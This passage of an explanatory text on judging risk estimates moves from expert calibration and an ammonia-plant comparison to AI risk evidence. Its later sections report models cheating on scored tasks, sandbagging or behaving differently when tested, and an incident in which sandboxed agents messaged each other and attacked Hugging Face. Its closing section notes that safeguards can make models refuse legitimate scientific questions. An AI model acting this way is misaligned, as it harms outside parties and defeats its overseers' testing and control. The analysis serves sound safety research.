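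Performance weighting did better than equal weighting because its distributions were more informative. Its average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 (a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5). Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because the loss of calibration is modest. It may be less attractive for a safety decision, since an analyst who must be sure that a failure rate does not exceed some limit may prefer a wide range that usually contains the truth.

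Other researchers found weaker support for performance weighting. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time and predicted its answer with weights based on the others. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the sample to 40. Cooke objects that this test is biased against performance weighting, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that question. Colson and Cooke also found large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

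Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts with high scores were merely lucky by shuffling the answers at random among the experts on each panel. If luck explained the scores, the differences between experts should have been similar in the real and shuffled panels. They were far larger in the real panels, so some experts were better than others at answering seed questions.

None of this shows that those experts are better at the real questions, because all the tests use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts rarely learn the answers to the real questions, since they would not need experts if they could easily observe the answers. An expert who knows how many valves stuck last year may know little about how often a new kind of tank will burst. A very low score is still a good reason to distrust an expert, because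 someone whose ranges are too narrow on familiar matters is unlikely to do better on unfamiliar ones. A high score is weaker evidence that an expert is reliable, and its strength depends on how closely the seed questions resemble the real ones.

### Forecasts of rare accidents

The real questions in safety analysis often concern events that almost never happen. Suppose that an analyst gives each of 100 similar plants a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident in each of the next ten years. That makes 1,000 forecasts, which we can treat as independent. If they are all correct, the expected number of accidents is

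1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1,

and the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

The analyst should therefore expect ten years without an accident, but such a record is weak evidence that she was right. If the true risk were ten times as high, there would still be a 37 percent chance of no accidents. One accident would count against her forecasts but would not prove them wrong, because there is nearly a 10 percent chance of one even if every forecast is correct. The comparisons of Shuttle and reactor predictions with the record had the same weakness, because they depended on a handful of accidents.

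The Brier score does not help to check estimates of very small risks. If no accident happens, an analyst who said 1 in 10,000 scores 0.00000001 and one who said 1 in 1,000 scores 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, and an analyst who said that an accident was impossible would get the perfect score of 0.

The analyst's good record on common events, where she is calibrated at 10 percent and 80 percent, does not show that she can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The 1,000 forecasts may also come from one fault tree. If the tree leaves out a shared cause of failure, they are all wrong together, and they amount to much less evidence than 1,000 separate judgements.

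### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Analysts can compare an estimate with other people's estimates even if nobody can compare it with the truth. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams of experienced risk analysts assessed the same ammonia store for a European project called ASSURANCE. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents and could visit the site once.

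Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen. The seventh only counted how many independent failures each accident would require. The six teams' estimates for the same accident differed by a factor of up to about 25,000. The coordinators then realised that some teams had assumed different facts. For one pipe, the assumed length ranged from 10 to 900 metres. They fixed such details and asked the teams to calculate again. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for four of the eleven accidents:

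| Accident | First round | After fixing shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| The connection to a truck breaks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| The connection to a ship breaks | 1,400 | 600 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues say the remaining differences were mostly factors of 10 to 100, except for the truck connection, but in their own figures four of the eleven accidents had a spread of more than 100. For the burst truck tank, the spread became much larger in the second round because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

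The high figure for the truck connection came from a team that divided the accident into four causes. The team found failure data for only one and guessed the other three. These guesses made up most of its total. The other teams' estimates differed by a factor of 40. For the refrigerated tank, two teams consulted the same source and chose figures that differed by a factor of 50.

The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. One team estimated that if a ship's tank ruptured in calm weather, the gas could kill people up to 65 metres away, while two others estimated 10 kilometres. Estimates of how much of the ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8 to 60 percent.

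These differences would have affected where people could live. Five teams produced comparable maps of the area where an accident at the plant would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a resident each year. The area's average radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres across the maps. A house 500 metres away would be inside the area on four of the five maps.

The six teams agreed much more closely on the order of the risks. For example, they all ranked a truck's tank bursting among the least likely accidents. An owner could reasonably use such an analysis to decide which part of the plant to improve first, even if it could not show that the plant met a numerical limit.

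### What disagreement and agreement reveal

Disagreement reveals errors even when nobody knows the true value. If two estimates of the same frequency differ by a factor of 14,000, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of at least

√14,000 ≈ 118,

wherever the truth lies. The teams' stated ranges should be wide enough to allow for errors of that size. In an earlier European exercise on reliability, which Lauridsen and colleagues cite, they were not. Each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of the estimates from all the teams. Risk analysts, it seems, are overprecise in their own work as well as in quizzes.

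Some disagreements arise because teams interpret the question differently. When the teams assessed a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some imagined the tank vanishing and releasing everything at once, while others imagined the inner tank breaking and the concrete wall around it holding the liquid. Each estimate may have been reasonable for the accident its team imagined. Comparing the reports exposes an ambiguity that a reader of only one would miss.

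Agreement between the teams is much weaker evidence. The ammonia teams drew on many of the same handbooks, and all used the same basic type of model for how gas spreads. If that type of model were wrong for ammonia, they could all have agreed on a wrong answer, just as separately written programs can contain the same mistake.

*Escape from Zanzibar* describes measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 that converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one accepted today. One explanation is a bandwagon effect, in which experimenters look harder for mistakes when a result differs from earlier ones and stop looking when it fits. Agreement between risk analysts is stronger evidence if they used different data and methods and did not see one another's results before finishing.

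### Scoring the steps before an accident

Analysts usually build an estimate for a rare accident from estimates of more common events, which they can check against observations. In the earlier warehouse example, the probability that a fire would spread depended on how often the workers left a door open. The analyst could write down a 90 percent range for that frequency, put a sensor on the door, and check after a month whether the measured frequency falls within the range. If she does this for 50 quantities and only 25 fall within her ranges, she has good reason to doubt her final estimate too.

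Near misses can provide a similar test. Suppose that each of the 100 plants needs emergency cooling once a year and relies on two pumps like those in the first fault tree. The analyst's forecast of 1 in 10,000 then assumes that the pumps fail independently, each once in 100 demands. The same reasoning predicts how often exactly one pump will fail:

2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198.

Over ten years, she should therefore expect 0.1 accidents but about 20 near misses. If her estimate is right, the number of near misses will usually fall between 12 and 29. If 60 occur, each pump probably fails about three times as often as she thought, and two independent pumps would fail together about nine times as often, so she can correct her estimate without waiting for an accident.

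The test can miss a large error in the accident forecast. If one pump failure in ten disables both pumps, as in the earlier example, an accident is nearly eleven times as likely as she forecast, but the expected number of near misses in ten years is about 18, which is too close to 20 for anyone to tell the difference.

To detect the shared cause, the analyst has to score a prediction that depends on it. If every plant starts both pumps together once a month as a test, the plants will run 12,000 tests in ten years. Both pumps should fail in about one of those tests if they fail independently, and in about 13 if the shared cause exists.

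## Claims about the risks of AI models

Analysts who assess AI models rarely have evidence as clear as the results of 12,000 pump tests. In the largest published trial of whether these models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused, only nine of 153 participants completed the main tasks.

### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, language models (the AI models behind chatbots) did very well on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models also help people do laboratory work, an effect researchers call uplift.

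In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 77 novices could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five without them (6.6 percent).

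These figures do not rule out uplift from the models. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent would succeed without models and 40 percent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

A satellite operator can ask whether an alarm would have sounded if a collision had been coming, and the same question applies here. If the models had doubled the odds, the trial would still have found no significant effect 64 percent of the time. If they had made no difference, it would have found none about 95 percent of the time. By the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, the lack of a significant effect favours "no difference" over "doubled odds" by only

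(0.95 − 0.64) / (0.95 + 0.64) ≈ 0.19.

Against tripled odds, the measure is about 0.56.

Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of people without them. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a person with a model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or they may have more than doubled it. The same analysis gives an 85.5 percent probability that the models helped at least slightly.

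The pooled estimate deserves some caution because the team decided to use it only after seeing how few people had finished. The trial does support the conclusion that, for these models and these novices, a fivefold or greater increase in success on a typical task is very unlikely.

### From mid-2025 models to later ones

Whether the result applies to later models depends on why the earlier ones helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work needs skills that text cannot teach. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single language model.

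Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In the DNA task, people first had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. But many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of these succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as

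12 / 29 ≈ 41 percent,

instead of 12 in 56, or 21 percent. A better model could correct the choice of DNA without giving anyone steadier hands, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Newer models still make other mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan complete DNA experiments. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent overall and failed 14 of 50 planning tasks in all ten attempts. This is consistent with the reanalysis, because planning a whole experiment is harder than choosing pieces for one.

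Novices may also get better at using the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent on tasks done entirely on a computer. (The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates.) On one difficult virology test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts scored 22 percent, novices with models scored 28 percent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own. The novices evidently didn't get much of the help the models could have given them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model.

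For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A much smaller study can't give a reliable answer about a new model either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes giving novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Reflection's own model, Beam, or another model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says that because the sample was small and contained an outlier, it can conclude only that neither model offers material uplift. But these limitations are a reason to leave the question open. Comparing two models also shows only which one helps more, so Reflection would need a group with no model to measure uplift.

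### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the 2025 trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
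| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All the groups overestimated how well the novices and the models would perform. The superforecasters came closest, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The table cannot show whether the forecasters were calibrated, because it covers only one trial with two outcomes.

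Forecasts of AI progress on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have tended to be wrong in the other direction. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. Because the forecasters expected too little improvement on benchmarks and too much practical help from it, raising or lowering every forecast would not correct the errors.

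The institute also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent after they learned the trial's results. The absence of such an outbreak would support both figures almost equally. The forecasts also moved closer together, but this is weak evidence that they became more accurate, because the forecasters had seen one another's answers.

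### Eleven hours or 270

A study's result can depend on how the researchers score the data, even when they have plenty of it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cases where the model cheated. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

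An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model attempts 100 tasks, each of which would take a person 20 hours. It solves 40 as intended, fails 30, and gets the other 30 "right" by a forbidden shortcut, such as copying the answers from the scoring program. There are three ways to calculate its success rate:

- Count cheating as failure: 40/100 = 40 percent.
- Leave those tasks out: 40/70 ≈ 57 percent.
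- Count cheating as success: 70/100 = 70 percent.

The model's time horizon is below 20 hours on the first count and above 20 hours on the other two. Running more tasks would make each percentage more precise, but the percentages would still differ.

How to score tasks on which a model cheated depends on the claim the score is meant to support. An employer who wants to know how much work the model will do properly should count cheating as failure. A developer who wants to claim that the model cannot carry out long, dangerous tasks should not count it that way, because the model might have solved the task without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest estimate of the model's ability, which is the least cautious estimate for that claim. Excluding the tasks avoids assuming either success or failure, but it assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the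 rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard.

A model's test result can depend as much on the software around it as on how the test is scored. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, when it ran with specialised software unavailable to rival developers, and 62.7 percent with the test's neutral software.

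A score may also be a poor guide to other kinds of work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons exaggerate what models achieve in real research, because tasks that a computer can mark are tidier than most work. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. These data are closer to real work than a benchmark is, but ordinary use does not show the most that a determined person could get from a model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

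### When a model can detect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It matters when the model behaves differently as a result, either by avoiding harmful actions it would take in real use or by underperforming on tests of dangerous skills (sandbagging). In either case, a reassuring test result no longer supports a claim about real use, so the possibility of such behavior is an undercutting defeater.

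Suppose that an analyst gives a model a 90 percent chance of being safe, an 8 percent chance of being openly harmful, and a 2 percent chance of being harmful only when it detects no test. An openly harmful model would pass her test 10 percent of the time, and the other two kinds would always pass. The model passes. Her probabilities should now be about

| | Before the test | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
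| Safe | 90% | 97.0% |
| Openly harmful | 8% | 0.9% |
| Harmful only when it detects no test | 2% | 2.2% |

The test has nearly ruled out open harm, but safety is still 45 times as likely as hidden harm, just as it was before the test. A thousand more passes would not change that ratio. Navaie (2026) says in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. That is only barely true in this example, because the pass raises the probability of hidden harm from 2 to 2.2 percent and raises the probability of safety by many more percentage points.

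Further tests help if the model sometimes fails to detect them. If it misses one test in ten and then behaves harmfully, 50 tests would catch it with probability

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

This assumes that the model might fail to recognize each test independently of the others. If all 50 tests share the same telltale format, the model may detect every one, and the analyst has learned no more from 50 tests than from one. She would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or other evidence, such as records of ordinary use or a study of the model's internal workings.

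### The Hugging Face incident

A test can also rest on a false assumption that the model is isolated. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, AI models that can use tools and carry out long tasks. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have isolated them. According to the investigation METR published in August, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

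The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. The belief that the agents were isolated was therefore false for at least a week before OpenAI discovered the error.

The belief that the agents were isolated rested mainly on the sandbox. This was a good reason for the belief, but somebody still had to check that the sandbox worked. Before the test, an engineer could have tried to contact an outside computer from inside the sandbox, or one agent from another. This would have revealed an ordinary mistake in the settings. It might not have revealed a gap that only a skilled attacker would find, and the purpose of the test was to see how skilled the agents were. During the test, any message between agents was evidence that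 they were not isolated. A monitor that the agents could not alter, set to raise an alarm at the first such message or unexpected outside connection, would have had tens of thousands of chances to detect one.

The number of agents made the assumption more fragile. Suppose that each agent had only 1 chance in 10,000 of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of 1,200 would find it is

1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11,

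and if the agents can exchange messages, one discovery is enough for all of them. An analyst who assessed the agents one at a time would have missed this. She would also have been wrong to treat their results as 1,200 independent trials.

OpenAI then built a test, based on the incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48 percent of the time, and that Astra never did. How strong this evidence is for Astra depends on the number of runs. By the rule of three, zero cases in 1,000 runs would still be consistent with a rate of 0.3 percent, or three or four agents in a group of 1,200. A zero for one model also does not establish that the next model will do as well. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release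 of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and Reuters reports that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Safety cases for AI models

Some AI developers have begun to set out their evidence in safety cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a number on the confidence that one deserves. They applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a model argument that an AI system could not help anyone carry out cyberattacks. The part had only seven components. To be 95 percent confident in the overall claim, they would have needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since

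0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

In a case with 100 such components, the same 99.3 percent would give an overall confidence of only about 50 percent.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3 percent confidence, especially in judgements about future events. They point out that the calculation assumes the components are independent and must all be true, and that separate arguments for the same claim might need less confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby have since advised against multiplying probabilities in most situations. Barrett's team also tried using language models instead of an expert panel to supply the probabilities. Others can repeat this procedure exactly, but doing so will also reproduce any mistake the models share.

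In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm, and that tests indicate Gemini does not meet these requirements.

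Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and four other outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes the first part, in which DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm. The reviewers cite two incidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion. In 2012, a programming error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

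The reviewers define severe harm as starting at $1 billion. The Knight Capital loss was below that threshold, but the CrowdStrike loss was well above it. DeepMind could answer that both losses were accidents, whereas its argument is about deliberate sabotage. That would save the argument, but the case would then not cover severe harm from a model's ordinary mistakes, which the reviewers also consider possible.

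On the second part, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers tried comparing how likely the test results would be if each claim were true or false, as Rushby recommends. They found this helpful for thinking but considered the numbers too subjective to report. They did not estimate overall confidence because too many objections remained unresolved.

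The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case for a release decision or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which would be too strict for a research exercise. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of that method. But the validity of the review's criticisms does not depend on who made them, and anyone can check the CrowdStrike example.

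Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers generally use safety cases. In aviation, they say, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. If developers use the name "safety case" without the methods behind it, the long use of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust theirs. Feakins and colleagues warn that the result could be "paper safety", a document that merely approves what the developer has already decided.

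The Nimrod safety case shows that this danger is real even in aviation. It is less clear how well the remedy would work for AI, because an AI model's behaviour comes largely from training. Its developers cannot point to a design decision behind each safe action, as an engineer can for a brake. Development records would still help a reviewer. If they showed, for example, that the developer had removed dangerous material from the training data, the reviewer could check whether the model had learned it anyway.

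### Checking and understanding

Outside checks of safety research also seem to be rare. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems' aims compatible with human values) and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. A larger study with two coders is under way.

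Navaie proposes eight principles for research on AI safety, including independent verification and an explicit account of the remaining uncertainty. Journals, funders and laboratories could score papers against these principles. A high score would mean that other people can inspect the evidence and challenge it. It would not show that an AI model is safe, since even a well-documented study can reach a false conclusion.

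A safety case can also be sound even if the person who approves it doesn't understand why. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this is becoming more likely because developers work under time pressure and AI systems can write documents that seem coherent even if nobody understands them. They want the approver to sign a statement of what he or she understands, including the system, its surroundings and the argument for its safety. In it, the approver should also list what he or she does not understand and say whether it matters.

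An assessor would test the person's ability to explain the argument, reason from it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it, and revise it when the evidence changes. Someone who had only memorised the summary might be able to explain the argument but would probably struggle with the rest. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for an invented robotics company and devised tests for it, but nobody has taken them yet. People who are good at talking about safety cases might therefore score higher than people who make good decisions.

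### Acting before the evidence is complete

Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. The companies were describing the limits of their evidence, not claiming to know that the models would give such help, so a later trial with no significant effect does not prove them wrong.

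One reason to act early is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter, argues that overlooking a real biological risk costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose that a safeguard costs $10 million and the harm it is meant to prevent would cost $100 billion. The safeguard is worth its price if it lowers the probability of that harm by more than

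10 million / 100 billion = 1 in 10,000.

No trial with 153 participants could show that the probability of harm is too low to justify safeguards. But the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution against a large enough imagined harm, so a developer still needs some evidence that the harm is possible and that the safeguard would reduce it. Besides costing money, safeguards have other drawbacks, such as making models refuse legitimate questions from scientists.

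Another reason is the time that trials and filters take. A member of the trial's team, writing for METR, says the study needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and that developers released four leading models while it ran. Effective filters take months to build, so a developer who starts only when a trial has found a danger will be too late for the model tested, and perhaps for its successor.

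METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that it runs on its own computers. A developer that lets people download a model cannot do this because it cannot take the copies back, so it needs stronger evidence before the release.
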